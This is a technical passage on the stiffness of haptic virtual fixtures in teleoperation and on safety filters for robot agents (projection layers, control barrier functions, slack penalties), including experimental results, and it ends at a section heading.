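Users were less safe with a soft fixture on the remote robot and none on the operator device, because the controller settings let the robot follow the hand partway past the boundary. The servo that pulls the robot after the hand is half as stiff as the soft fixture that holds it back. If nothing else touches the robot, the two forces balance when the robot has gone one third as far past the boundary as the hand has. If the hand goes 6 mm too far, the robot goes 2 mm into the forbidden region. A fixture on the operator device helps by stopping the hand. But with the most informative link, which sent back both position and force, users were equally safe with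 every fixture.

The ranking for submittance was nearly the reverse. Users kept the most control when the operator device had no fixture and the remote robot had a soft one or none. They had less control with a soft fixture on the operator device, and the least with a hard fixture on the operator device or an infinitely stiff one on the robot. No combination was best on all three measures, and Abbott and Okamura conclude that the choice depends on the application.

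Abbott and Okamura were surprised that the infinitely stiff fixture was not significantly safer than many of the others, since it is the only one that can guarantee that the robot stays out of the forbidden region. Their explanation is that the users knew where the region was, could see the robot approach it, and slowed down. They expect stiffer fixtures to do better when the user cannot see well or doesn't realize that a region is forbidden, and they propose experiments to test this. The study also had only six users, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two fixtures are equally safe.

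Stiffness also caused a less obvious problem in the pressing task. Some of the fixtures kept the robot from reaching the full 4 mm. Users were told to stop when they judged that the robot had reached the right depth, and the wall's resistance led them to judge this too early. Operators who rely on the feel of a fixture can therefore mistake its boundary for the real one.

### Guidance in the wrong place

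The users in both experiments knew when they were working against the fixture, but an operator whose fixture comes from a faulty map may not. Van Oosterhout, Wildenbeest and colleagues studied this situation in *Haptic Shared Control in Tele-Manipulation* (2015), with a view to maintaining ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Remote handling equipment there will have to remove nine-ton components. Under load, the equipment can sag 80 mm from where its model places it, and a model that corrects for the sagging in real time can still be wrong by about 5 mm.

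Fourteen people used a force-feedback arm to insert a simulated welding tool into a tube. The tool's tip was 30 mm wide, the clearance was 0.1 mm, and the tool had to go 140 mm deep and then turn 90 degrees. A guidance fixture pulled the hand toward a prescribed path like a spring. In some trials the path was correct, and in others it was 7.5 or 17.5 mm too high or too low. The subjects knew the guidance might be inaccurate, but the size and direction of the error changed at random from trial to trial. They saw the task only from above, so they could not see a vertical error.

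The table gives mean times in seconds, averaged over two qualities of force feedback. The whole task includes the final turn, which took less than a second in every condition.

| Guidance | Free movement | Final approach | Insertion | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 7.8 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Correct | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 12.1 |
| 7.5 mm too high | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.3 | 12.2 |
| 7.5 mm too low | 4.0 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 14.6 |
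| 17.5 mm too high | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| 17.5 mm too low | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 21.3 |

Correct guidance cut total task time by more than a quarter. Guidance with a small error kept much or all of that benefit, depending on the direction of the error. Only the large downward error made people slower on average than they were with no guidance.

Nearly all the damage happened during insertion. In free space, a hand that is 17.5 mm too low meets no obstacle and can correct later. Once the tool is in the tube, the tube holds it in place while the fixture keeps pulling sideways. At the fixture's stiffness of 300 N/m, an error of 17.5 mm produces a steady force of about 5 N. This force presses the tool against the tube wall, which increases friction and jams the tool.

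Steering effort, measured as the sum of all the operator's hand rotations, followed the same pattern. Insertion took about 49 degrees of steering with correct guidance, 79 degrees with none and 191 degrees with guidance that was 17.5 mm too low. In free movement, even the worst guidance added less than 3 degrees compared with correct guidance, and operators still steered less than they did with no guidance.

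The direction of the error mattered because of how the gripper held the tool. A downward pull tended to tilt the tool into a jam, while an upward pull worked against jamming. The researchers had added a force to keep operators from resting their arms on the guidance, and this may also have contributed to jams when the path was too high.

Van Oosterhout and colleagues compared a good connection with one that was much softer, had a heavier remote robot and transmitted only slow changes in force. Better force feedback made the task faster overall, but they found no evidence that it reduced the harm done by misplaced guidance. They had expected it to help people notice the error and cope with it. It probably didn't because the guidance force and the contact force reach the hand through the same handle, so the operator feels only their sum. When the tool jammed, people seemed confused. With poor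 feedback and the lowest path, some could not always tell whether they had put the tool into the tube or underneath it.

This weakens one argument for soft fixtures, that a person will feel the resistance, realize the map is wrong and push through. That worked for people who already knew where they wanted to go, but those guided only by the feel of the handle often could not tell a wrong fixture from a tight tube.

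Without guidance, though, people inserted the tool faster through the poor, soft connection (3.1 seconds) than through the stiff one (5.1 seconds). A tool that can shift a little slides into a tight hole more easily. This softness came from the link between the hand and the robot, so a designer who wants softness in a task like this doesn't have to get all of it from the fixture.

The experiment used only one stiffness of guidance in each phase, so it measured how much harm a wrong fixture did but not how that harm changes with stiffness. Van Oosterhout and colleagues expect a softer fixture to do less harm when it is wrong, because the operator can overrule it more easily, but also to give less clear guidance when it is right. The random order of errors probably made the task harder than some real ones, because an operator whose fixture was always off by the same amount might learn to allow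 for it.

### A dial for softness

If softening a fixture reduces accuracy only a little when the fixture is right, a designer can soften it to protect against the times when it is wrong. Inui and Ryu (2025), in *SoftNash*, measured this loss of accuracy with a fixture whose softness depends on a single number, τ (tau). They were mainly concerned that hard fixtures "fight" the operator, which tires people and makes them feel that they are not the ones doing the task.

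Their controller chooses the assisting force u that minimizes a cost. In one dimension, the cost at each moment is

cost = q·e² + r·u² + τ·s·(u − αh)²

where e is the distance from the target, h is the operator's command, α is a fixed scaling factor, and q, r and s are fixed weights. The first term penalizes error and the second penalizes using a lot of force. The last term penalizes any difference between the assisting force and the operator's own command, and τ sets how much this counts. The controller also takes into account how its force will affect future error. The name comes from the Nash equilibrium in game theory, because Inui and Ryu treat the person and the robot as two players with separate costs. In the experiment, the controller simply took the person's command as given and computed its best response.

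With everything else held fixed, the best response in one dimension is a weighted average:

u = (w·u₀ + τs·αh) / (w + τs)

Here u₀ is the force the controller would apply if it ignored the operator's command, and w is a weight that depends on r and on the future cost. At τ = 0, only the fixture's correction remains. As τ grows, the assisting force approaches a copy of the operator's command. If w is twice s, for example, the correction has half the weight at τ = 2 and a fifth at τ = 8. The effect of a given τ therefore depends on the other weights, and a good value on one device may not be good on another.

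Twelve people used a stylus attached to a force-feedback device to follow a point moving unpredictably in three dimensions. Each person did one 60-second trial in each of eight modes: no assistance, a conventional stiff fixture, and SoftNash with six values of τ. Afterward they rated their workload from 0 to 100 and their sense of agency, the feeling of being in control, from 1 to 7.

Inui and Ryu also calculated a "conflict energy" by adding up the work the fixture did against the motion of the stylus. Moments when the force and the motion pointed the same way counted as zero.

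| Mode | Tracking error | Conflict energy | Workload | Sense of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional fixture | about 9 mm | 0.053 J | 44.0 | 2.05 |
| τ = 0 | about 9 mm | 0.040 J | 43.9 | 2.68 |
| τ = 1 | about 9 mm | 0.020 J | 32.5 | 3.68 |
| τ = 2 | about 9 mm | 0.012 J | 26.8 | 5.39 |
| τ = 3 | about 9 mm | 0.017 J | 35.4 | 5.28 |
| τ = 5 | about 11 mm | at most 0.014 J | 44.7 | 5.66 |
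| τ = 8 | about 14 mm | at most 0.014 J | 57.8 | 6.18 |
| No assistance | about 15 mm | 0 J | 65.0 | 6.37 |

Up to τ = 3, people tracked the target about as accurately as with the conventional fixture. At τ = 2, conflict energy was 77% lower than with that fixture, and workload was the lowest of any mode. At τ = 8, the fixture helped very little. People felt in control, but they found the task tiring because they had to do almost all of the tracking themselves. Workload was also high at the other end of the scale, where people were working against the fixture.

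Even the conventional fixture did only as much work against the hand in a minute as it takes to lift 100 grams by about 5 cm. People using it still had a very low sense of agency, so a fixture can be unpleasant without being physically hard to overcome.

The claim that moderate softness does not reduce accuracy needs some caution. The reported statistics imply a standard error of about 1.8 mm for a comparison between two modes, so a loss of 3 or 4 mm could have gone undetected. That would be a large loss next to an error of 9 mm. A bigger experiment might show that accuracy does fall somewhat at τ = 2.

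Inui and Ryu also combined accuracy and conflict into a single score with equal weights. The highest score was 0.89, at τ = 2. No assistance scored 0.83, above the conventional fixture's 0.76, because without assistance there is nothing for the operator to conflict with. Giving accuracy most of the weight would put the conventional fixture ahead of no assistance. In direct comparisons, moderate softness did not score statistically significantly higher than the conventional fixture after correction for multiple comparisons.

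In this experiment the fixture always pulled toward the correct target, and conflict came only from small differences in how the person and the controller moved toward it. So the study supports some softness for comfort even when the fixture is right, but it did not test whether τ = 2 is soft enough for someone to override a fixture that is wrong.

### How often the fixture is wrong, and what a mistake costs

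These experiments do not point to one best stiffness, but their results fit a simple account of what the best stiffness depends on. Suppose the fixture is wrong on a share p of occasions. The average cost of using it at stiffness K is then

C(K) = (1 − p) · C_right(K) + p · C_wrong(K)

where C_right and C_wrong are the costs when the fixture is right and when it is wrong. For guidance fixtures, extra stiffness usually lowers the first cost and raises the second. The two curves also seem to have different shapes. When the guidance was right, the last increase in stiffness brought little. People on the Steady-Hand Robot did about as well at a ratio of 0.3 as at 0, and SoftNash users did about as well at τ = 3 as at τ = 0. If the fixture is ever wrong, this favors a setting somewhat softer than the hardest available.

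The times from the tube experiment allow a rough calculation of when a fixture is worth using. Compared with no guidance, correct guidance saved 4.7 seconds and guidance that was 17.5 mm too low added 4.6 seconds. If those were the only two possibilities and only time mattered, the fixture would be worth using as long as it was right about half of the time. If every insertion with the wrong guidance also broke a part that took an hour to replace, the fixture would have to be wrong less than about once in 770 insertions. The error rate a designer can accept from the same fixture, at the same stiffness, can therefore change by a factor of several hundred depending on the consequences of a mistake.

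For forbidden regions, by contrast, a soft wall in the right place often does more harm than a hard wall in the wrong place. The soft wall may let the tool into an artery, while the misplaced hard wall may only force the surgeon to take a longer route. C_right then falls steeply as stiffness increases, right up to the hardest setting, so a designer has good reason to choose a hard fixture even if the map is sometimes wrong. If the surgeon urgently needs to reach something behind the misplaced wall, a softer fixture may again be better.

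Recent work also finds that the best setting varies with the surroundings. *Selecting haptic guidance models in teleoperation* (Boulay, Vulliez and Daney, 2026) compared three ways of generating guidance forces in six versions of a vertical farming task. A spring and damper worked best in cluttered scenes. A potential field, in which the guidance force depends on the position in the workspace, worked best in open space but was risky near obstacles. In trials of *Stiffness Copilot* (2026), a robot whose own stiffness changed during the task pressed more lightly on objects than a constantly stiff one and generally let people finish faster than a constantly soft one.

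Most of these studies measured accuracy, time and effort, which vary in every trial, so a dozen people are enough to show clear differences. Serious accidents are rare, and experiments of this size are too small to reveal much about them. Abbott and Okamura's study is the most relevant to harm, because they measured how well each fixture kept the robot out of a forbidden region. They ran 144 trials of each of their nine combinations. If a fixture has no serious accident in 144 independent trials, its true accident rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 trials without an accident, and those trials would have to include the conditions in which accidents happen, such as a blocked view or a boundary the operator does not know about.

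## Moving a proposed action into the permitted set

A hard safety layer for a learned agent executes the permitted action nearest to the proposed one. If a_p is the proposed action, the layer executes the permitted action a that minimizes ‖a − a_p‖². The agent gains nothing by proposing a more extreme action. For example, if the speed limit near a wall is below 2 m/s, the agent approaches the wall at the same speed whether it proposes 2 m/s or 20 m/s.

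### The nearest permitted action

With a single linear constraint, the answer is a short formula. Let g·a be the speed at which action a takes the robot toward the boundary, and let b be the highest speed the layer allows in that direction. The constraint is g·a ≤ b. If the proposal breaks it, the layer has to reduce g·a by the excess, g·a_p − b. Changing the action in a direction parallel to the boundary doesn't affect g·a and only adds to the distance from the proposal, so the shortest correction points straight against g:

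a = a_p − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a_p − b) / (g·g))

If the proposal already complies, λ is zero and nothing changes.

Suppose a gripper is moving to the right at 0.5 m/s, so that a_p = (0.5, 0), and a slanted wall lies in the direction g = (0.6, 0.8). The gripper is then approaching the wall at 0.3 m/s. If b is 0.1 m/s, then λ = 0.2 and the executed action is (0.38, −0.16). The gripper now approaches the wall at 0.1 m/s but still moves at 0.41 m/s, because the layer has mostly changed its direction. Slowing it to the same approach speed without turning it would have left a total speed of only 0.17 m/s. At the wall itself b is zero, and the layer removes all motion into the wall while keeping the motion along it. An admittance-type fixture with a ratio of 0 does the same with the motion a surgeon's push would produce.

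Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added this formula as a "safety layer" to a neural network that was learning to control simulated objects. Rather than write down the physics of the tasks, they trained a small second network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task to estimate g from the current state. In two tasks the agent moved a ball inside a box, and in the other two it steered a spaceship between walls. The layer began correcting the agent's actions slightly before the walls, and the agent never broke a constraint in ten training runs of each task. When they instead penalized the agent for going near the walls, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every setting.

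Dalal and colleagues found that more accurate predictions did not always make the layer work better. When they repeated one random action throughout each training episode, the second network made smaller errors than when they drew a new action at every step, but the layer performed worse. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the average error.

The formula applies only when one constraint is active at a time. In a corner, a correction for one wall can push the robot into the other. Newer layers pass all the constraints to a numerical solver, which finds the action nearest to the proposed one that satisfies all of them. This is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) checks 679 points on a robot arm and the object it is holding, with two constraints per point, and the solver takes about 1.4 milliseconds.

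### Slowing down before the boundary

The limit b has to shrink as the robot gets closer, or the robot will arrive at full speed with no room to stop. Control barrier functions provide such a limit. A control barrier function h is positive inside the permitted set and zero at its boundary, and the layer allows only actions for which

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive number. If h is the distance to a fixed obstacle and v is the speed toward it, this becomes

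v ≤ αh

At a remaining distance of h = 0.5 m and α = 2 per second, the speed limit is 1.0 m/s. The layer passes a proposal of 0.8 m/s unchanged and reduces one of 1.5 m/s to 1.0 m/s. At 0.25 m, the limit is 0.5 m/s. If the agent keeps proposing 1.5 m/s, the remaining distance shrinks as h₀e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

The next table shows how α affects an agent that keeps proposing 1.5 m/s. The braking figures follow from the formula, since a robot moving at the limit must decelerate at αv.

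| α (per second) | Layer starts slowing the robot at | Time from there to 1 cm | Hardest braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 cm | 2.2 s | 3 m/s² |
| 5 | 30 cm | 0.7 s | 7.5 m/s² |
| 10 | 15 cm | 0.3 s | 15 m/s² |

α sets how early the constraint acts. Unlike a fixture's stiffness, it has no effect on how far past the boundary the robot can go, because the robot stays out of the obstacle at every setting. A low α slows the robot gradually but restricts it well inside the permitted set. An arm 1 cm from an object may approach it at up to 10 cm/s if α is 10, but only 2 cm/s if α is 2. A high α leaves the robot more freedom but needs strong motors, since 15 m/s² is about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity.

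The same condition covers moving obstacles. If an obstacle approaches at speed w, the robot's speed limit becomes v ≤ αh − w. An obstacle approaching at 0.3 m/s lowers the limit in the first example from 1.0 to 0.7 m/s. When h is smaller than w/α, the limit is negative and the robot has to back away. If the robot is already outside the permitted set, h is negative and the condition forces the robot back toward the boundary. Wilkinson and colleagues rely on this when an arm picks something up, because the object starts in contact with the table.

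### How often the layer has to act

A computer applies the condition at intervals and holds each action until the next update. If updates are T seconds apart, a robot moving at the limit covers a distance αhT before the layer can correct it again:

h_next = h − αhT = (1 − αT)h

The result stays at or above zero only if αT ≤ 1. With α = 2 and 20 updates per second, αT is 0.1, so the robot covers at most a tenth of the remaining distance in each step. With α = 30, αT is 1.5. The layer would then allow 3 m/s at a distance of 10 cm, and a robot moving at that speed would be 5 cm inside the obstacle at the next update.

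Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, prove a version for systems whose speed can change between updates. Their condition also caps the rate at 1/T, and it lowers the speed limit by ½Tη, where T is the time between updates and η bounds how fast the approach can accelerate during that time. With 20 updates per second and η = 2 m/s², the reduction is 0.05 m/s. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves a weaker result without such a correction, that the system stays within a slightly enlarged permitted set if the error from holding each action is small enough.

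Current robot filters keep αT within the limit of 1. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) uses α = 10 at 20 updates per second, so αT is 0.5. *Your Model Already Knows* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the limit in its constraint, which requires h to keep at least a fraction 1 − γ of its value from each step to the next. Here γ corresponds to αT and can be at most 1.

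The ceiling on haptic stiffness has a similar form. For a spring wall without simulated damping it is K ≤ 2b/T, where b is again the device's physical damping. If the device has almost no mass, the spring pushes it back from a depth x at a speed of (K/b)x, so K/b corresponds to α and the ceiling becomes αT ≤ 2. When αT is between 1 and 2, a state near the boundary crosses it, comes back and crosses again, by less each time. In a haptic wall this is a vibration that dies out. For a safety layer the first crossing may be the accident, so the limit is half as high, αT ≤ 1. A haptic engineer can also raise the ceiling on K by adding a damper, but in this simple model the designer of a safety layer can raise the ceiling on α only by making the layer act more often.

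### Where the constraint comes from

Many robot filters build h from geometry. Agarwal and Raghunathan enclose the gripper, wrist and forearm in five ellipsoids and the hazard in a sixth, and h measures the gap between them. Wilkinson and colleagues divide the workspace into small cells, mark those where the sensors detect something, and solve Poisson's equation for h. The solution resembles the temperature in a heated room where every obstacle stays at zero degrees. h is zero on all surfaces, positive between them, and smooth, so the layer can calculate which motions reduce it.

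Detailed maps take time to compute. In tests, updating h with 1 cm cells throughout a cube 2.4 m wide took 262 milliseconds, during which an obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s travels 13 cm. The update took 6.5 milliseconds with 3 cm cells, and 8.5 milliseconds with fine cells only around the task.

A geometric filter also needs to identify which object the robot is supposed to touch. Park and colleagues found that part of a robot policy's neural network reliably focuses on the object the policy is about to approach. They use this signal to pick out the target at each step and treat everything else as an obstacle. If the signal is unclear, the filter treats the target as an obstacle too.

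A barrier function's guarantee depends on many assumptions. Agarwal and Raghunathan name a hazard that does not move, exact knowledge of the robot's state and of all shapes, a safe starting point, continuous correction, and at least one permitted action at every moment. Their installed filter estimates shapes from cameras, holds each action for 50 milliseconds, and updates the hazard's position every fifth step, so they present the reduction in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee. The guarantee in *VLPSA* requires sensors that never underestimate an obstacle and motors that follow the commanded speeds.

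Distance alone is a poor guide when the robot or vehicle cannot stop quickly. A car driving at 20 m/s toward a wall 10 m away has not hit anything, but if it can brake at only 8 m/s² it needs 25 m to stop. Reachability analysis deals with this by looking ahead. It gives each state the value

V(s) = the smallest h along the future path, if the system does its best to stay safe

In the example, V is 10 − 25 = −15 m, so the car can no longer avoid failure. The filter has to keep the system where V is positive. If V is calculated exactly, this is the largest set in which any filter could keep the system, so the filter doesn't rule out any state unnecessarily. Exact calculation requires known dynamics, a precise definition of failure and a small number of variables.

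For camera images, engineers train a network to estimate V instead. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one that also takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". It scores each proposed action by the worst moment it predicts will follow. If the score is too low, the filter generates and scores alternatives, then executes the acceptable one closest to the proposal. The filter still searches for the nearest permitted action, but it does so by sampling instead of using a formula, and without a guarantee.

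To train such a network, somebody also has to define failure. Tabbara and colleagues tested whether models that interpret images and text could do this by showing eleven of them 250 pictures of failures and 250 of acceptable states. The most accurate model recognized 95% of the acceptable states but only 56% of the failures, so the researchers trained the filter with distances from the simulator.

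The system in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) learns a model of the robot's dynamics from data, then trains a filter inside that model to avoid both failures and states where the model's predictions are uncertain. The permitted set is small at first and grows as new data make the model more reliable. On a pole-balancing task and a simulated walking robot, the agent failed at least 100 times less often during training than with any of three other methods. The filter makes the real system safe only to the extent that the model is accurate where its estimated uncertainty is low.

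### What current filters achieve

The table gives simulation results from 2026. The first three rows use the robot policy π0.5 on versions of SafeLIBERO, a set of tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. In the last two rows, the filter received exact object positions. Each cell gives the figure without the filter, then with it.

| Filter and test | Episodes with a collision | Task success | Success without a collision |
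|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, mostly moving hazards | 66% → 27% | 63% → 61% | 29% → 50% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, fixed obstacles | 77% → 9% | 49% → 56% | 18% → 52% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles (average of four task sets) | 76% → 27% | 69% → 69% | 21% → 56% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, grasping | 76% → 46% | 100% → 60% | not reported |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping | 84% → 48% | 62% → 9% | not reported |

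The tests counted collisions differently, so the rows can't be ranked against each other. Agarwal and Raghunathan counted any episode in which the hazard moved by more than 1 mm. If only episodes in which the robot touched the hazard are counted, the rate fell from 54% to 13%. In a test with a small physical arm and a hazard carried by hand, the arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 episodes without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed 13 placements without the filter and 11 with it.

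Avoiding collisions with the geometric filters reduced overall task success only slightly and sometimes increased it, since a robot that knocks something over may be unable to finish. The learned filter allowed more collisions and reduced success far more, especially in wiping. All of these filters are hard, meaning that no term in their calculations trades safety against the task, but the robot still hit something in 9% to 48% of episodes.

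### How a hard layer still fails

Most of the remaining collisions seem to come from errors in the layer's model. When Wilkinson and colleagues left the object in the gripper out of the model, collisions rose from 9% to 23%. Park and colleagues compared their filter with one that mapped the obstacles only at the start of each episode. When the obstacles moved, the robot using the outdated map collided in 71% of episodes, almost as often as with no filter.

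Measuring a hazard's position more often helps only up to a point. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with a hazard that moved 30 cm and stopped, the collision rate was between 23% and 25% whether the tracker measured the position at every step or only at every twentieth. The tracker misplaced the hazard by about 5 cm however often it measured. Even with exact shapes and positions, the collision rate was 18%. Much of that may be because the filter does not guard the elbow or upper arm and only approximates how the other parts of the arm will move.

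Sometimes no action is permitted. Suppose an obstacle 2 cm from the arm is approaching at 0.5 m/s, and α is 10. The arm then has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or more, which is impossible if its top speed is 0.2 m/s. The designer has to decide in advance what the filter does in such cases. Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter executes the agent's original action and records the event, while the filter of Park and colleagues stops the arm. Executing the original action may cause the collision the filter is meant to prevent, but stopping may leave the arm in the obstacle's path.

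The problem can also arise when nothing is moving toward the robot. The projection formula divides by g·g, so the correction grows as the action's influence on the constraint weakens. If the layer has to reduce g·a by 0.2, the action must change by 0.2 when g has length 1, and by 2 when g has length 0.1. If g is zero, no action affects the constraint. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) analyze this in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* for a filter that corrects the torques of a robot arm. The filter uses the same formula to keep a learned measure of the arm's deviation shrinking. They show that the states in which torque has no influence on this measure generally form a whole surface, so the arm may well reach them. The filter always has a permitted action only if the measure shrinks quickly enough by itself in those states.

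A layer that keeps the robot safe can also prevent it from ever finishing its task. If the agent heads straight for the middle of a wide obstacle, the projection removes the forward motion and leaves no sideways motion. The robot creeps toward the boundary while the agent keeps proposing the same motion. Wilkinson and colleagues saw failures of this kind when the robot needed a longer plan to get around something, particularly while it was carrying an object. In other failed episodes, the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching. Agarwal and Raghunathan note that the policy sends ten actions at a time and does not observe the filter's corrections until the next batch, which makes recovery harder.

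The results for fixed hazards show stalling. Without a filter, 9% of the episodes in which the robot avoided the hazard ended with the task unfinished. With a version of Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter, the share rose to 29%. Some of the unfinished episodes would have ended in a collision without the filter, so not all of them are cases of over-blocking.

A drop in task success can be misleading for the same reason. On the SafeLIBERO tasks that vary the object to be picked up, the filter of Wilkinson and colleagues lowered success from 49.5% to 39.0%. But more than half of the successes without the filter involved a collision, and the filter raised the rate of collision-free success from 20.8% to 38.2%.

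Eisele and colleagues found clearer evidence that a filter can be stricter than necessary. They normally train their filter with a penalty for ruling out more actions than it needs to. When they removed this penalty in the pole-balancing task, the filter still prevented failures well, but the agent performed worse.

Tabbara and colleagues measured over-blocking most directly. They placed two objects in each scene, named one as forbidden, and drove the robot toward each in separate trials. In the grasping task, the robot reached the permitted object in 74% of the trials aimed at it and hit the forbidden object in 26% of the trials aimed at it. In the wiping task, the figures were 56% and 38%. If the filter caused all the misses, it blocked 44% of the permitted contacts in wiping and still let through 38% of the forbidden ones. The filter often fails to distinguish the two objects, so making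 it stricter would probably block more permitted contacts too.

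## Letting the projection give way

A designer can soften a safety layer by letting it execute actions beyond the limit, at a price. Take a single constraint g·a ≤ b, with g of length 1, and add a slack s to the limit:

g·a ≤ b + s, with s ≥ 0

Suppose the agent's proposal exceeds the limit by d. An action that exceeds it by only s lies at a distance d − s from the proposal, so the layer chooses the s that minimizes

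(d − s)² + the price of s

How the layer yields depends on the penalty weight and on whether the penalty grows in proportion to the slack or to its square.

### Squared and linear penalties

With a squared penalty the price is λs². (Here λ is the penalty weight, and no longer the size of a correction.) The total is lowest where −2(d − s) + 2λs = 0, which gives

s = d/(1 + λ)

The layer lets through a fixed share of any excess, just as an admittance ratio lets through a fixed share of a sideways push. A weight of λ = 3 lets through a quarter. The ratio of 0.6 that Okamura and Chang recommended for guidance corresponds to λ = 2/3, and a ratio of 0.3 to λ = 7/3. Only an infinite weight would give a ratio of 0.

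With a linear penalty the price is ρs. The total is lowest where −2(d − s) + ρ = 0, and since slack cannot be negative,

s = max(0, d − ρ/2)

Under the linear penalty, the layer holds the limit exactly up to an excess of ρ/2 and lets any further excess through in full, much as a fixture with a yield force gives way above a certain push. Under the squared penalty, the layer always accepts a little slack, because the penalty for a very small violation is almost zero rather than ρ per unit.

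The table shows both for a limit of 10, with λ = 3 and ρ = 6.

| Proposal | Excess | Executed, squared penalty | Executed, linear penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | none | 9 | 9 |
| 12 | 2 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 14 | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 22 | 12 | 13 | 19 |

The linear penalty restricts small excesses more than the squared penalty does, and large ones much less. If an agent usually overshoots only slightly, the linear penalty removes the excess completely. If it occasionally proposes an action far past the limit, the squared penalty removes most of the excess. Under either penalty, an agent can exceed the limit by more if it proposes a larger action, which a hard layer prevents.

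The same weight can make a constraint soft in one state and stiff in another. *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026) gives the squared-penalty solution for a g of any length, as part of a filter for commands to a power grid. The slack is then d/(1 + λ‖g‖²). When g has length 0.1, so that the action has little influence on the constraint, a weight of 3 lets through 97% of the excess. The softened layer avoids the huge corrections that a hard projection makes in such states, but it does so by leaving most of the excess in place. For an excess of 0.2, it changes the action by less than 0.06 instead of by 2.

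### A barrier function as a spring

For a moving robot, a designer needs to know where many slightly excessive actions will take it. Let x be the distance the robot has gone past the boundary, so that h = −x. The barrier condition then limits the outward speed to −αx, which means that the robot has to move back. If the agent keeps proposing an outward speed v, its excess is v + αx, and a layer with a squared penalty lets through a share 1/(1 + λ) of that:

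dx/dt = −αx + (v + αx)/(1 + λ) = (v − αλx)/(1 + λ)

The robot comes to rest where this is zero:

x = v/(αλ)

A steady push f penetrates a spring wall of stiffness K to a depth of f/K. Here the proposed speed replaces the push, and αλ replaces the stiffness. With α = 5 per second and λ = 10, if the agent keeps proposing 0.5 m/s outward, the robot gets 1 cm past the boundary. Doubling α or λ halves that distance. When the agent stops pushing, the robot returns to the boundary. In a hard layer, α only affects how early the robot slows down, but with slack it also affects how far past the boundary the robot can go.

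Without the barrier term, the same penalty gives no such protection. Suppose the layer sets the limit on outward speed to zero at the boundary and everywhere beyond it. With λ = 10, it lets through 1/11 of the 0.5 m/s, so the robot drifts outward at 4.5 cm/s for as long as the agent keeps commanding outward motion. Each action, checked on its own, would show only a small violation, but after 10 seconds the robot would be 45 cm past the boundary.

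A linear penalty combined with a barrier function keeps the robot inside as long as v is at most ρ/2. Above that, the layer allows slack of v + αx − ρ/2. The αx in the slack cancels the αx in the barrier constraint, so the robot moves outward at a constant v − ρ/2 however deep it gets. If the penalty is ρs + λs² instead, the robot stays inside up to the same threshold, and above it comes to rest at a depth of (v − ρ/2)/(αλ).

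The next table compares these four versions for an agent that starts at the boundary and pushes outward for 10 seconds, with α = 5 per second, λ = 10 and ρ = 0.8 m/s.

| Layer | Depth at 0.3 m/s | Depth at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, speed limit only | 27 cm | 45 cm |
| Squared penalty, barrier function | 0.6 cm | 1 cm |
| Linear penalty, barrier function | 0 cm | 100 cm |
| Both penalties, barrier function | 0 cm | 0.2 cm |

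### How far bounded slack can take the system

The 1 cm in this example follows from a more general result. If the slack never exceeds δ, then

dh/dt ≥ −αh − δ, and therefore h ≥ −δ/α

When h falls to −δ/α, the right-hand side of the first inequality is zero, so h cannot fall any further. In the example, the slack at rest is v/λ, or 0.05 m/s. Dividing by α gives 1 cm, so the robot goes exactly as far as the bound allows.

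Control theorists first proved this kind of result for disturbances, such as gusts of wind or motor errors. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) showed that a barrier function draws a system back after it has been pushed out of the permitted set, and that under a small persistent disturbance, the system still stays within a larger set. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) restated the second property, which earlier work had defined as input-to-state safety, in terms of a permitted set and derived the formula with division by α.

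The result has conditions. The system must start inside the enlarged set, and the barrier inequality has to hold throughout that set, including the part outside the original boundary. The effect of the disturbance on h also has to be bounded, which does not follow from the disturbance being small. Kolathaya and Ames illustrate this with the system

dx/dt = −x + x²u

where the permitted set is x ≤ 2. With no control, x shrinks toward zero from any positive value, so the system is safe. A constant disturbance of u = 1 makes x grow at a rate of 2 when x is 2, and faster and faster after that. Adding a control of −x², which resists more strongly where the disturbance has more influence, keeps x below 2.25 for the same disturbance.

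Albustami and colleagues apply the result to slack. They also cover commands that affect the protected quantity through several stages, as when a layer controls a robot's acceleration but has to limit its position. Each stage has its own rate α, and the designer divides the slack by all of these rates to find the penetration it allows. With rates of 5 and 4 per second, a slack of 0.2 m/s² allows a penetration of 1 cm.

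A penalty alone does not provide the bound δ. Under the squared penalty, the slack at rest is v/λ, which grows with what the agent proposes. To get a guarantee, the designer has to cap either the proposals, for instance at the robot's top speed, or the slack. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits its safety claims to cases with no slack or an explicit bound on it. It also reports the frequency and amount of slack separately from the violation rate, because a step that uses slack is no longer certified safe, even if no violation occurs.

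### When no action is permitted

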